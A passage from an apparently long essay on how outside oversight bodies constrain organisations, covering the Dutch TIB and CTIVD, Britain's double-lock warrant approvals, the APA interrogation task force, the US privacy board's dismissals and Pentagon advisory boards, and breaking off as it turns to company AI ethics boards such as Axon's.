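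Something similar can happen under the American statute. The energy secretary accepted a 2020 recommendation on nuclear safety requirements in 2021, but in July 2026 the board was still waiting for outstanding items from the implementation plan. A count of adopted recommendations would record that recommendation as a success and the rejected tritium recommendation as a failure. Yet the tritium rejection at least gave the board a public claim to check, namely that existing work would make the facilities safe enough. In 2023 the board asked for annual reports on that work, and the department missed the one due in April 2026.

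It is harder for a department to substitute written replies for action when the panel asks for something an inspector can check on site. An inspector can see whether Building 235-F has electrical power, but a department can revise a set of requirements for years and present each new draft as progress. It also matters who decides that the work is finished. At Savannah River, the department declared its plan complete in 2020, but the board kept the recommendation open for almost five more years.

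Deadlines are easy to set, and even a company can adopt them voluntarily, as Meta did for its Oversight Board. It is harder to make anyone care when the organisation misses one. The safety board can only tell Congress about a missed deadline. Congress changed the law in 2019. In November 2026, members of the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) asked the department's acting inspector general to look into the new directives, which the department had issued three months earlier.

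## Veto: bodies whose refusal stops an operation

An American energy secretary who disagrees with the nuclear safety board can reject its recommendation and publish the reasons. A Dutch minister cannot reject the TIB's rulings, which are binding. In Britain, ministers need a judge's approval before the intelligence agencies can use their most intrusive powers. The Netherlands and Britain both publish how often the reviewers refuse, but the figures are harder to interpret than they look.

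### The Dutch procedure

Suppose the AIVD, the civilian service, wants to hack the phone of a man it suspects of planning an attack.

1. The AIVD writes a request, and the interior minister decides whether to authorise it. (Requests from the MIVD, the military service, go to the defence minister.)
2. If the minister agrees, the request goes to the TIB, which has two members with long experience in the judiciary and one technical expert.
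3. The TIB asks whether the hack is necessary, whether the harm is proportionate to the aim, whether a lighter method would do, whether the hack is as targeted as possible, and whether the request meets the formal requirements.
4. If the TIB finds the authorisation unlawful, it lapses, and the AIVD may not hack the phone. The service can change the request and try again.
5. If the TIB finds it lawful, the AIVD usually has three months, after which the minister and the TIB must both consider any renewal.
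6. A separate supervisor, the CTIVD, checks during and after the operation whether the AIVD kept to the rules.

In an emergency the minister can authorise an operation orally and the service can start at once. The TIB then reviews the authorisation while the operation is running. If the TIB finds it unlawful, the service must destroy whatever it has collected.

The TIB issued 4,615 rulings in 2025, about 96% of them within a week of the minister's decision. If its three members spent 40 hours a week ruling on requests together, they would have less than half an hour for each one. Advisers prepare the cases, and some requests are renewals of operations the members already know, but the workload is still heavy.

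### The British double lock

In Britain, a minister decides whether to issue a warrant, for example to intercept someone's calls, and a Judicial Commissioner, who is a serving or retired senior judge, must then approve the decision. Officials call this the "double lock" (ministerial statement carried by Parallel Parliament, 2025). For some police hacking warrants, a chief constable takes the minister's place.

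Under the *Investigatory Powers Act 2016*, a Commissioner who refuses to approve a warrant must give written reasons. The minister can then ask the Investigatory Powers Commissioner, who heads the system, to decide instead. In urgent cases the minister can issue the warrant first, and a Commissioner must rule on it within three working days. A refusal ends the warrant, and the Commissioner can order the destruction of material collected under it, but anything the agency did under the warrant before the refusal remains lawful.

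Both systems review legality but word the standard differently. The TIB tests the minister's authorisation directly against its five requirements. A Judicial Commissioner reviews the minister's conclusions on necessity and proportionality, using the principles a court would apply in judicial review. Critics of the law worried about the judicial review wording because British courts traditionally overturned a decision only if no reasonable official could have made it, a standard known as the Wednesbury test after a 1947 case.

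The difference matters if a minister wants to tap the phone of a suspect's sister, who has done nothing wrong, for six months. A Commissioner using the Wednesbury test would approve the tap unless the minister's decision was close to absurd. But Computer Weekly reported in 2018 that the Commissioners would not limit themselves to that test. IPCO (2018), the office that supports them, set out a stricter approach in an advisory notice that April. A Commissioner asks whether the aim is important enough to justify intruding on a right, whether the tap would serve that aim, whether something less intrusive would do, and whether the result strikes a fair balance. The Commissioner might refuse the sister's tap because a month would be enough. The TIB would probably ask similar questions, since it sets a higher bar for proportionality when the services want to spy on "non-targets", people or companies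 they do not suspect of being a threat.

### How often the reviewers refuse

The British figures come from IPCO's *Annual Report of the Investigatory Powers Commissioner 2024* (2025). They include a much larger number of requests for communications data, such as who called whom and when. IPCO's own staff decide on these requests for the police and other authorities. The Commissioners' total is the sum of the categories for which IPCO lists refusals.

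| | TIB, 2025 | Judicial Commissioners, 2024 | IPCO staff, communications data, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions | 4,615 | About 7,200 | 320,539 |
| Refused | 206 (4.5%) | 13 (0.2%) | 65 (0.02%) |
| Queried or sent back | No figure | 93 | 29,129 (9.1%) |
| Withdrawn by the applicant | No figure | No figure | 8,558 |

The TIB's refusal rate is about 25 times the Commissioners', but that doesn't make it 25 times as strict. When a Commissioner has doubts, the applicant can often explain or revise the request before the ruling, and most of the 93 queries ended in approval. Even if all 93 counted as refusals, the British rate would be only about 1.5%. The TIB also asks questions before it rules, so its 4.5% refusal rate doesn't capture its full effect either.

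Refusals alone understate how closely IPCO's staff check applications for communications data. The staff rejected only 65 but sent back about one in eleven for more work, most often because the applicant had not shown that the data was necessary. Other reasons were more clerical, such as wrong dates or a box ticked by mistake, so the number sent back probably overstates how often the staff changed what the police did.

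Some Dutch refusals also result from incomplete paperwork. The refusal rate rose from 3.6% in 2024 to 4.5% in 2025, but the TIB considered just over a quarter of the AIVD's refusals and about 15% of the MIVD's avoidable, usually because the request left out required information. The TIB linked this partly to the AIVD's decision to do less internal legal checking. A higher refusal rate can therefore mean that a service has become less careful, not that the commission has become stricter.

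In nearly 70% of the refused cases, the service later submitted a revised request that the TIB approved. Some revisions were substantial, such as using a power against fewer people. The services either did not resubmit the other 60 requests or resubmitted them and were refused again. These 60 made up 1.3% of all requests, or about one a week. Some involved non-targets, and others were early steps towards collecting data in bulk.

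Many of these are unusually clear cases of influence on the four-part test. The service submits a written plan, and the body refuses it with a dated objection. If the service then makes a narrower request, there is little need to look for another explanation, because it could not legally have carried out the first plan.

### Two commissions that each refuse 2%

Suppose two countries each have a commission that received 3,000 requests last year and refused 60 of them, or 2%.

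In the first country, intelligence officers proposed 3,430 operations, of which 500 would have been unlawful. The service's lawyers knew what the commission would refuse, so they stopped 430 of these themselves. The other 70 reached the commission, which refused 60 and let 10 go ahead.

In the second country, officers proposed 3,000 operations, and 500 would again have been unlawful. The lawyers sent all of them to the commission because it rarely objected. The commission refused 60 of the unlawful operations because the proposals were too badly written to ignore, and the other 440 went ahead.

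| | Commission that deters | Commission that approves nearly everything |
|---|---|---|
| Unlawful proposals | 500 | 500 |
| Stopped by the service's own lawyers | 430 | 0 |
| Requests received | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| Refused | 60 | 60 |
| Unlawful operations that went ahead | 10 | 440 |
| Unlawful operations in a random sample of 200 approvals | About 1 | About 30 |
| Flawed test requests caught, out of 50 | About 43 | About 6 |

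The number of proposals that the lawyers stopped would distinguish the two commissions, but it is easy to manipulate. A service that wanted to look disciplined could draft ridiculous operations and then abandon them. Services also drop proposals because money is short or the suspect has left the country.

The sample of approvals is better evidence. Lawyers and technicians who took no part in the original decisions would reread 200 randomly chosen approved requests and count those that should have failed. Somebody would also test the body by mixing 50 requests with known flaws in with the real ones, though the result would mean little if those flaws were more obvious than the flaws in real requests.

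The reasons for refusals and what happened to the requests afterwards also help, and are easier to collect. The commission was mainly correcting paperwork if most of the 60 came back with a missing page added, but it was changing operations if they came back with fewer targets.

The TIB publishes much of this last kind of information, and IPCO does so for communications data. Neither has published a blind re-review of its approvals. The CTIVD is well placed to do one in the Netherlands, because it supervises the same operations and had no part in approving them. In Britain, the inspectors who check operations afterwards work for the same office as the Commissioners who approved them.

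### The complaint about cyber operations

The Dutch services argued that prior approval was too rigid for investigating state hackers. A hacker working for Russia or China can move to a new server overnight, and the services had to submit a new request before they could follow. To explore what was passing through an internet cable, the services had to justify looking at each channel before they knew what was in it.

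Parliament responded with a temporary law, which took effect on 1 July 2024 and expires after four years. It covers investigations into countries with offensive cyber programmes. Once an operation has approval, the services can add a target's new server or phone number without going back to the TIB. The CTIVD supervises these additions as they happen and can order the service to stop and destroy the data. The law also lets ministers appeal to the Council of State, the highest administrative court. Bert Hubert, then the TIB's technical expert, had resigned in 2022 in protest at the bill.

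The CTIVD was short of office space and staff, and could not fully supervise the law's new powers until October 2025. The TIB would consider requests under the law only if the CTIVD could supervise the resulting operations. In 2025 the services made just 70 such requests, 1.5% of the total, and the TIB found three of them unlawful.

The defence minister appealed against one of the three refusals and won. In May 2025 the court found that the TIB had misunderstood the scope of the authorisation and how the service would reduce the data it collected, and ordered a new ruling. This is a good argument for allowing appeals, since a commission can stop an operation by mistake. But the TIB now writes longer rulings that cover every legal point in case a court reads them. In a few operations it took more than four weeks to decide, so some requests were delayed by a law meant to help the services work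 faster.

Ministers reported in the Dutch government's *Invoeringstoets Tijdelijke wet* (2025), a review of the law's first results, that the parts in use had made the services faster and more agile. They based this on interviews inside the two services, and accepted that they could not yet say whether the law had achieved its purpose. According to the government's published answers (2026), D66 members of parliament asked what the ministers' optimism was based on, since neither the TIB nor the CTIVD had reached the same conclusion.

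The CTIVD had not used its new power to make binding rulings by December 2025. In a letter attached to the review, it explained that milder interventions had worked, partly because the services knew it could go further. This is plausible, and the CTIVD was directly involved, but a supervisor that had been too timid would give the same explanation. It is still unclear whether supervision during an operation catches as much as prior approval.

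### Objections to vetoes

The objection about delay is strongest for fast-moving work like this. For most other requests, a week's wait is tolerable, and both countries have an urgent procedure for when it isn't. The risk is that applicants will label too many requests urgent. By April 2024, police and other authorities in Britain were putting a quarter of their communications data applications in the most urgent category that IPCO handles, more than double the share in 2019. IPCO found that some authorities were misusing the category, and after it intervened the share fell to 18% by November. The share of requests to the TIB that were urgent also fell, from 5.7% in 2023 to 2.9% in 2025, after the TIB and the CTIVD pressed the services to submit the paperwork sooner.

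Another objection is that a veto narrows the discussion to whether an operation is legal, when a legal operation may still be foolish. Proportionality partly answers this, because a reviewer weighing harm against benefit must ask what the operation is likely to achieve. But a government that dislikes a legal standard can often change it. The Investigatory Powers Commissioner, Sir Brian Leveson, concluded that MI5 and GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, had not followed a paragraph in an official code about inviting companies to hand over communications data voluntarily. He also thought there was some merit in their complaint that the paragraph was unworkable. The government removed the paragraph in June 2025.

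Reviewers may also come to share responsibility for what they approve. In one case the TIB saw that it would have to refuse the renewal of an operation that had been running for years, because the service had applied under the temporary law. It contacted the service and suggested applying under the ordinary law instead. The service did, and the TIB immediately approved the request. The TIB worried that stopping the operation during an appeal could harm national security, and its advice was probably sensible. But a commission that has helped to keep an operation running will find it awkward to condemn that operation later.

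Leveson's office, IPCO, has also defended powers whose use its Commissioners must approve. The government can order a technology company to maintain the ability to hand over data when served with a warrant, and a Commissioner must approve the order. After Apple went to court over this power, IPCO complained in its annual report that critics were "crudely (and erroneously)" calling such a capability a backdoor. IPCO may be right about the law, but it is odd for a body that should be impartial to argue this in public.

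The usual safeguard against bias is to have a second body, with no stake in the approval, check what happened afterwards. The Dutch have had that arrangement since 2018 but are likely to give it up. The TIB and the CTIVD both want to merge into a single supervisor under a new law planned for 2028, so that the people who approve an operation can also see how it turns out. The CTIVD acknowledges the danger of bias and points to countries where a combined body is organised to limit it. Separate teams within one body would help, though they would still have the same boss.

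### One operation at a time

A veto over single operations gives a commission little control over a programme that grows one approval at a time. Dutch law has allowed the services to intercept internet cables in bulk since 2018. Most of the data concerns people who are not under investigation and never will be. The TIB wrote in its report on 2024 that it could not see results that matched the services' high expectations, and its view was largely the same a year later. Over that year the services added interception points, collected more data, used it in more investigations and assigned more staff to the work.

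The TIB can consider poor results when deciding on a renewal, and could in principle refuse one renewal after another. But each request concerns a particular investigation and may be reasonable on its own. No single request requires the TIB to decide whether the country should have the whole system. A company board that could halt the release of one AI model would have the same difficulty if it had no say over which model the company trained next.

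Ministers can also change a programme without submitting a request. After public opposition to the 2017 intelligence law, the government promised that the services would filter out traffic from sites like Netflix and Spotify before examining data taken from a cable. The temporary law exempted cyber investigations from that promise. In December 2025 ministers said that running two systems was impractical and that they planned to drop the early filtering for other investigations too, once parliament had debated it. Senators in the Dutch upper house were still asking about the risks in May 2026 (Eerste Kamer, 2026).

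British Commissioners have a little more control over programmes, because some of the warrants they review cover almost as much as a programme. They approved all 27 bulk interception warrants they considered in 2024. But Parliament left other decisions outside the double lock, and that year ministers issued 436 warrants for interfering with property and 92 for acts abroad under an older law without a judge's approval. When IPCO's inspectors asked for documents behind some of the authorisations for acts abroad, the foreign secretary refused, and they got them only after a formal demand to his successor.

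A commission that doubts a whole programme can still publish its doubts, as the TIB has done about cable interception in two annual reports. An advisory panel with no veto would have done roughly the same.

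## Appointment and dismissal of members

A right to publish or a veto is of little use if the organisation can fill the panel with people who won't use it. Whoever appoints the members can determine much of their advice before they first meet, and anyone with the power to dismiss them can end advice that has become unwelcome. Dismissals tend to make the news, but appointments seldom do and are rarely investigated afterwards. The American Psychological Association was an exception when it paid a lawyer to investigate how it had chosen one of its own task forces.

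### The psychologists' task force

After September 2001 the American military and the CIA used psychologists in interrogations. At Guantánamo Bay, psychologists sat on teams that advised interrogators on how to get prisoners to talk. By late 2004 newspapers were reporting that some of this advice had contributed to abuse. The American Psychological Association, the country's main professional body for psychologists, had to decide whether its members could ethically do this work. In 2005 it appointed a task force on ethics and national security.

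The task force had nine voting members, six of whom had military or intelligence ties. They included Morgan Banks, a senior Army psychologist who worked on training soldiers to withstand capture, and Larry James, who had served as a psychologist at Guantánamo. Several were therefore judging work that they or their colleagues had done. Russell Newman, one of the officials who sat in on the meeting, was married to an Army psychologist who advised on interrogations.

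The six task force members who worked with the Pentagon or the intelligence agencies were unlikely to conclude that psychologists should leave the interrogation room altogether. Military ties did not dictate a member's opinions, however. Michael Gelles, chief psychologist of the Navy's criminal investigators, had objected to abusive interrogations at Guantánamo in 2002, and his complaints reached the Navy's top lawyer. He probably did more to restrain interrogators than any of the civilians on the task force had been able to.

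The members met for one weekend in June 2005. Stephen Behnke, the association's ethics director, drafted the text as they met, and the board approved it within about a week, without waiting for the association's much larger governing council. The published report did not name the members.

It prohibited psychologists from taking part in torture or other cruel, inhuman or degrading treatment, and required them to report it. It also stated that advising interrogators was consistent with the association's ethics code, and that psychologists could help keep interrogations "safe, legal, ethical, and effective". Some civilian members had wanted to base the rules on international human rights law, but the final text relied mainly on American law. At the time, Justice Department lawyers were interpreting that law so narrowly that it permitted waterboarding. A psychologist could therefore comply with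 the ban on torture, as the government defined it, while assisting with methods that most readers would have assumed the ban covered.

The Defense Department found the task force's report useful. In 2006 the American Psychiatric Association told its members not to take part directly in interrogations, and a senior Pentagon health official then said the department would prefer psychologists to psychiatrists for its advisory teams. The department also drew on the report in its own guidance for those teams. It kept its supply of professionals and gained an ethical endorsement without having to change what they did, which makes this a fairly pure case of legitimation.

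One civilian member, Michael Wessells, resigned in early 2006. Another, Jean Maria Arrigo, later publicly criticised the process. The association had already adopted the text, so neither could change it.

### The Hoffman report and the reversal

In 2014 a book by the journalist James Risen accused the association of helping the government justify abusive interrogations. The association hired David Hoffman, a former federal prosecutor, to investigate. His report, published in July 2015, was more than 500 pages long and drew on a large collection of internal emails.

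Hoffman concluded that association officials, chiefly Behnke, had colluded with defence officials to produce guidelines no stricter than the Pentagon's own. The two sides had worked together in private on choosing the task force's members and on the key statements in its report. He thought the main motive was to please the Defense Department, an important employer of psychologists. He found that the association officials had reason to suspect abuse was continuing and had avoided asking, though he did not find that they knew.

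Behnke, Banks, James, Newman and Newman's wife, Debra Dunivin, rejected this account and sued for defamation in 2017. They said the military had already adopted policies against abusive interrogation by 2005, that Hoffman had overlooked some of these policies, and that what he called collusion was ordinary consultation with people who knew the work. Military psychologists within the association made similar criticisms.

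Much of this dispute is about motive, and Hoffman's critics may be right about some of it. An ethics director who emails an Army psychologist about a draft is not necessarily conspiring with him. But nobody disputes who was on the task force. The critics' best point is that the military's own rules were already strict enough. If so, guidelines that matched those rules were harmless but changed very little.

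The association's members had tried to change its policy in 2008, when about 59% of those who voted in a referendum wanted to keep psychologists out of detention sites that violated international law, unless they worked for the detainees or for an independent human rights group. The association was slow to apply the result, and the military kept using psychologists. In August 2015, a month after the Hoffman report, the governing council voted 157 to 1 to bar psychologists from national security interrogations. By the end of the year John Kelly, the general responsible for Guantánamo, had withdrawn psychologists from most dealings with detainees there because of the new rule.

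This case does well on the four-part test. The military planned to keep using psychologists, the association objected, and the military withdrew them, citing the objection as its reason. The military gave up little by then, because Guantánamo held few prisoners and most had been there for over a decade. An ethics rule adopted in 2005 would have affected far more interrogations, though the Pentagon would have fought it harder.

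The association had put much the same question to two very different groups, ten years apart, and received opposite answers. Membership cannot explain the whole difference, because the later group, the council, had also read the Senate's account of CIA detention and seen its own profession disgraced. But the council had one advantage unrelated to new evidence, which was that the Pentagon had no say in who its members were.

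### A privacy board inside the White House

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board is a better comparison, because Congress changed the rules on its members while leaving its basic job much the same. The board came out of the 9/11 Commission's recommendations. It examines whether the government's counterterrorism work takes proper account of privacy and civil liberties, and it advises and reports but cannot order an agency to do anything.

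Congress created the board in December 2004 and placed it in the Executive Office of the President. The president could dismiss any of its five members at any time. The board did not meet until March 2006.

White House staff made more than 200 changes to the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board's first report to Congress, in 2007. Lanny Davis, the board's only Democrat, resigned in protest that May. The administration regarded the editing as normal for a document from one of its own offices, and it had a legal basis for this view because the board was part of the White House. This also meant that the White House was editing a report on its own conduct.

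That August, Congress took the board out of the White House and made it an independent agency. Members would serve fixed six-year terms and need Senate confirmation, and no more than three could belong to one party. Davis's resignation helped make the case for these changes, but the House had already voted for similar ones in January.

The new rules had no effect for more than four years because the board had no members. The old members' terms ended in January 2008. The Senate confirmed no replacements under President Bush, and none under President Obama until August 2012, when it confirmed four members. It confirmed a chairman, David Medine, in May 2013. A few weeks later, newspapers began to publish the documents that Edward Snowden had taken from the National Security Agency (NSA).

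### The 22 recommendations of 2014

One of the first documents showed that the NSA was collecting records of most telephone calls in the United States. The records listed who had called whom, when, and for how long, but not what they said. The government relied on Section 215 of the Patriot Act, which allowed it to demand business records relevant to a terrorism investigation.

In January 2014 three of the board's five members concluded that Section 215 did not authorise the programme and that the government should end it. They argued that "relevant to an investigation" would have no meaning if it covered everybody's records. The board found no case in which the programme made a concrete difference to the outcome of a terrorism investigation. The other two members thought the programme was legal and wanted to keep it with more safeguards.

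That report contained 12 recommendations. In July the board made ten more about Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which lets agencies compel American companies to help collect the communications of foreigners abroad. The board found the core of the programme lawful and valuable, and asked for tighter rules.

A year after the board's first report, the government had still not adopted its main proposal, to end bulk telephone collection. The board's first progress report marked the proposal "Not implemented", in a passage that Common Dreams (2015) reproduced. The digital rights group EFF noted that other recommendations were waiting for the same bill, the USA FREEDOM Act, which Congress had failed to pass. The board pointed out that Obama could end the programme without Congress.

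Congress passed the act in June 2015, and the bulk collection ended that November. Phone companies would keep the records, and the NSA would need a court order to get particular ones. In February 2016 the board reported that the government had taken steps on all 22 of its recommendations and fully carried out many of them. The board was assessing its own success, and a count that includes partial steps has the weaknesses described earlier. But at least one of the recommendations, ending bulk collection, was a substantial and difficult change.

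How much of the credit for ending bulk collection belongs to the board is a different question. Without Snowden, there would have been no public argument for it to join. Four other things happened around the same time:

- In December 2013 a federal judge ruled that the programme was probably unconstitutional, though another judge upheld it eleven days later.
- That month a separate group of five experts, whom Obama had appointed after the leaks, recommended that the government stop storing the records itself.
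- On 17 January 2014, six days before the board published its report, Obama announced that he wanted to end the programme in its existing form.
- In May 2015 a federal appeals court ruled that Section 215 did not authorise the collection, and the section was due to expire weeks later.

The board had briefed Obama before his speech, so the order of publication slightly understates its influence. Its legal argument was also close to the one the appeals court accepted. Still, the programme would probably have ended without the board, and under the four-part test its influence counts as shared with at least three other sources of pressure.

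The recommendations on Section 702 are less famous but are better evidence that the board changed decisions. For instance, the board asked for NSA analysts to write down why they expected a particular foreign target to yield useful intelligence, a request that only someone who had studied the procedures would think to make. There was no public demand for this change, and Snowden's documents did not make it inevitable. The agency changed its procedures to require a written explanation.

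### One member left

In September 2023 the board published a second report on Section 702. By then the dispute was mainly about Americans' messages, which the agencies also collect when an American writes to a foreign target. The FBI could search the stored messages for an American's name without a warrant, and had done so improperly many times, including for people arrested in the racial justice protests of 2020. The three Democrats on the board recommended requiring court approval for such searches. The two Republicans, including Beth Williams, disagreed. Congress renewed the law in 2024 with new restrictions on the FBI, but an amendment to require a warrant failed in the House on a tied vote.

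On 21 January 2025, the day after Donald Trump returned to office, a White House official emailed two of the Democrats, Travis LeBlanc and Edward Felten, asking them to resign within two days. They did not, and the White House dismissed them, according to JURIST's *US federal judge rules civil liberties oversight board members were improperly fired* (2025). It also removed the third Democrat, chair Sharon Bradford Franklin, who did not join the others when they sued, according to Nextgov's *Judge overturns firing of Democrats on intelligence and privacy oversight body* (2025). One seat was already vacant, so only Williams remained, two short of the three members the board needs for a quorum.

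In October 2024, while the board still had a quorum, it adopted a policy that allows its staff to publish reports without one. It approved a new study of Section 702 that December. The staff published the results on 2 April 2026, less than three weeks before the law was due to expire.

The staff concluded that Section 702 was still one of the country's most valuable sources of foreign intelligence, and that the 2024 restrictions seemed to be working. FBI searches for information about Americans fell 87%, from 57,094 in 2023 to 7,413 in 2025, according to PCLOB's *Report on the Surveillance Program Operated Pursuant to Section 702* (2026). The FBI followed the rules in 98.5% of the searches it made between April and November 2024. The staff acknowledged that it was too early to judge the restrictions fully. They also worried that agents might miss a threat because paperwork and the fear of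 being punished for a mistake now led them to search too little.

### Whether to trust the 2026 report

Civil liberties groups criticised the report mainly because of who was behind it. Jake Laperruque of the Center for Democracy and Technology called it "a BethCLOB report", a pun on the board's initials. Kia Hamadanchy of the American Civil Liberties Union said nobody should take it seriously. Senator Ron Wyden, a long-standing critic of the law, pointed out that Williams had worked in Trump's first administration. Nextgov's *Single-member surveillance watchdog backs 702 powers, raising independence questions* reports these remarks and the board's reply that professional staff wrote the report under rules adopted by the full board.

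That defence is stronger than it may sound, because the members who voted for the policy and the study included people Trump later dismissed. The staff's main finding also had outside support. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which reviews the programme each year, wrote in March 2025 that the FBI seemed to be improving, and the Justice Department's inspector general reached a similar view that October. Even if the staff were biased, the FBI probably was breaking the rules much less often.

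The choice of figures deserves some suspicion, though. The summary's headline fall of 87% compares 2023 with 2025, which leaves out a rise of about a third from the 5,518 searches the FBI made in 2024. Searches involving sensitive subjects, such as politicians, journalists and religious groups, rose from 227 to 839. The staff reported that increase, but they warned about too few searches rather than too many.

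A fuller board would probably have argued about this in print. In 2014 and 2023 the members split three to two on the most important question, and readers could compare the majority's reasons with the minority's. By 2026 the three members who had outvoted Williams in 2023 were no longer on the board. The staff limited their study to what had changed since 2023, so they had little reason to reopen the question of court approval. This could happen without anyone falsifying a finding or pressuring the staff.

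Williams also published an article, which appears on the board's own *Events and Press* page, urging Congress to renew the law. Members of oversight bodies are entitled to opinions, but when a board's only member campaigns for a programme that its staff must assess, readers will find it harder to believe that a critical report was ever likely.

The staff have also criticised the agencies. In another report listed on the same page, they found that the FBI's process for ranking domestic terrorism threats lacked rigour and had little effect on where resources went. But this criticism is mostly about whether the process works, and the FBI's leaders might have made it themselves.

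The surveillance court may also have found worse problems with Section 702 that the public could not see. On 17 March 2026, about two weeks before the staff published, the court approved the programme for another year. A senator has said that the ruling "found major compliance problems" (Rijo, 2026, *US surveillance ruling 72 days overdue for release, privacy group EPIC sues*). The government was supposed to release the ruling within 180 days, by 13 September, but had not done so when a privacy group sued in November. The problems may not involve the FBI's searches. Until the ruling is public, the staff's favourable summary is difficult to check against the latest evidence.

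The report did not get the law renewed that year, if that was its aim, and an endorsement from a board with one member does not seem to have reassured many doubters. *Congress Approves Six-Week Patch of Controversial Spy Powers* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) reported that Congress passed short extensions in April, the second of them to 12 June. Congress then let the law lapse, though agencies can keep collecting until March 2027 under the court's existing approval. *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026) attributed the collapse in Democratic support to Trump's choice of a loyalist housing official to run the intelligence agencies temporarily. Senior Democrats on the intelligence committees were trying again to renew the law in November.

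### Trump v. Slaughter

In May 2025 Judge Reggie Walton ruled for LeBlanc and Felten, finding their dismissals unlawful and ordering the board to treat both men as members. Less than six weeks later the appeals court in Washington suspended his order while it considered the government's appeal. In October it put the appeal on hold until the Supreme Court decided a similar case, according to Bloomberg Law's *Appeal of Trump's Privacy-Board Firings Put on Hold by D.C. Cir* (2025).

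The similar case concerned Rebecca Slaughter, a member of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition and consumer law. Trump dismissed her in March 2025 because her service was "inconsistent with [the] Administration's priorities", according to the letter quoted in Gibson Dunn's *Supreme Court Rules Independent Executive Agencies Unconstitutional* (2026). The law allowed a president to remove commissioners only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance, a restriction the Supreme Court had upheld in Humphrey's Executor in 1935.

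On 29 June 2026 the court ruled six to three for Trump and overruled Humphrey's Executor. Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that the Constitution gives all executive power to the president and that the commission exercises some of it, so the president must be able to remove its members. Justice Sonia Sotomayor, dissenting, called the decision "egregiously wrong". On the same day the court declined, for the time being, to let Trump remove Lisa Cook, a governor of the central bank (Bomboy, 2026, *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*). It has since refused to hear appeals from dismissed members of two other agencies, one for civil servants' employment cases and one for labour disputes.

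*Slaughter* did not automatically settle the privacy board's case. One remaining question is whether Congress protected the members at all, since the statute does not say that a president needs a reason to dismiss them. LeBlanc and Felten argued that Congress implied this requirement in 2007, when it gave members fixed terms and deleted the words about serving at the president's "pleasure", according to MLex's *PCLOB members tell US appeals court Congress insulated board from presidential control* (2025). The Justice Department answered that Congress would have written such a restriction if it had wanted one.

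The other question is whether such protection would be constitutional, and Slaughter considerably strengthens the government's position on that. LeBlanc and Felten still have an argument, because the board makes no rules, brings no prosecutions and imposes no fines. If it only studies and advises, it might not exercise the executive power that concerned Roberts. But LeBlanc and Felten must win on both questions to prevail.

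The case was still undecided in mid-November 2026, when the Brennan Center, a legal policy institute, published *Court Should Protect Independence of Privacy and Civil Liberties Watchdog* (James, 2026). Days later, an appeals court panel was considering how Slaughter applied to the removal of members of "two obscure government boards", according to *DC Circuit weighs Trump's takeover of two agencies after Slaughter ruling* (Birle, 2026).

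Even a complete legal victory for Felten and LeBlanc would not give the board a quorum. According to Walton's order (U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, 2025), Felten's term ended in January 2025, he could have stayed on for at most another year, and LeBlanc's term runs until January 2028. If LeBlanc returned, the board would have two members, one fewer than it needs for a quorum, and Trump would still decide whether to nominate a third.

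Over the board's whole history, the number of filled seats tracks its output better than the rules on dismissal do.

| Period | Rule on dismissal | Members | Work on surveillance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 to January 2008 | At the president's pleasure | 5, then 4 | A report edited by the White House |
| 2008 to August 2012 | Fixed terms | None | None |
| August 2012 to 2016 | Fixed terms | 4 or 5 | Two reports with 22 recommendations |
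| Early 2017 to October 2018 | Fixed terms | 1 | No new board reports |
| October 2018 to January 2025 | Fixed terms | Up to 5 | A second report on Section 702, with dissents |
| Since late January 2025 | In dispute | 1 | Staff reports |

In the second and fourth rows, the law protected members as much as it ever would, but few or no members were in office. A president who never nominates anyone gets much the same result as one who dismisses the board, and faces fewer lawsuits. The nuclear safety board lost its quorum mainly through a lack of nominations.

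### The Pentagon's boards

Members of the Pentagon's advisory boards have no such protection against dismissal. In the last months of Trump's first term, the department removed several long-serving members of the Defense Policy Board, including the former secretaries of state Henry Kissinger and Madeleine Albright. It also appointed political allies to other boards. Corey Lewandowski, a former Trump campaign manager, was appointed to the board that advises on business practices.

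After becoming defence secretary in January 2021, Lloyd Austin dismissed several hundred members from dozens of boards, not just the recent appointees, and ordered a review of which boards the department needed. This was even-handed, but it also removed scientists whom nobody had accused of anything, and boards stopped work for months. The Defense Innovation Board, whose AI principles the department had adopted a year before the dismissals, resumed in 2022 with a new chairman, the former New York mayor Michael Bloomberg.

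In April 2025 Pete Hegseth again dismissed the boards' members, including those of the Defense Policy Board, and the department said it wanted fresh thinking. Nobody has shown that a particular piece of advice provoked either round of dismissals, so neither is evidence that a board was about to change a programme. But both show how easily a secretary can replace every adviser at once.

Dismissing every member may discourage frank advice less than dismissing only some. If all members lose their seats when the government changes, nobody could have kept theirs by being more agreeable. When an organisation removes only the member who objected, the others can see that objecting puts their own seats at risk. A purge probably has a larger effect on the panel's next membership, because the new secretary chooses it. The study of campaign donations described earlier found that federal committees lean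 towards the president's party.

### Members the organisation did not choose

A panel can get around this by choosing its own members, as JASON does. In 2002 DARPA, the Pentagon research agency that then funded JASON, asked it to admit three people the agency had selected. JASON refused, and DARPA ended the contract. Another Pentagon office soon took over the funding. In 2019 that funding was also at risk, and the National Nuclear Security Administration stepped in to keep the group going.

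Both times, JASON kept control of its membership only because another part of the government was willing to fund it. A group with a single client would have had to choose between accepting the three new members and closing down.

Security organisations also have power over advisers they did not appoint, because advisers need clearance to see secret material. Oppenheimer left the General Advisory Committee in 1952 but remained a consultant to the Atomic Energy Commission. By 1954 the commission's chairman was Lewis Strauss, who had opposed the committee's advice on the hydrogen bomb. On 29 June that year, the commission voted four to one to deny Oppenheimer his clearance, a day before his contract was due to expire.

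The original charges against Oppenheimer included his opposition to the hydrogen bomb. The commissioners said they relied instead on defects in his character and his associations with communists, and some of his conduct had been hard to defend, such as a false story he told security officers during the war. But his contract was due to run out the next day, and other scientists who advised the government noticed that Strauss had not let it expire. In 2022, 55 years after Oppenheimer's death, the energy secretary, Jennifer Granholm, vacated the decision because the process had been flawed.

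## Company ethics boards: Axon, Google and Meta

Companies usually have more control over their ethics boards than governments have over theirs, because no law requires the boards to exist. Google ended its external AI council in 2019 by adding a short note to a blog post, while a president who wants to get rid of a troublesome board has to leave its seats empty or risk a lawsuit from its members.

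The best-documented company ethics board advised Axon, the American firm that makes the Taser and is the main supplier of body cameras to US police. The board published its advice, and most of its members later explained publicly why they had left.

### How Axon's board worked

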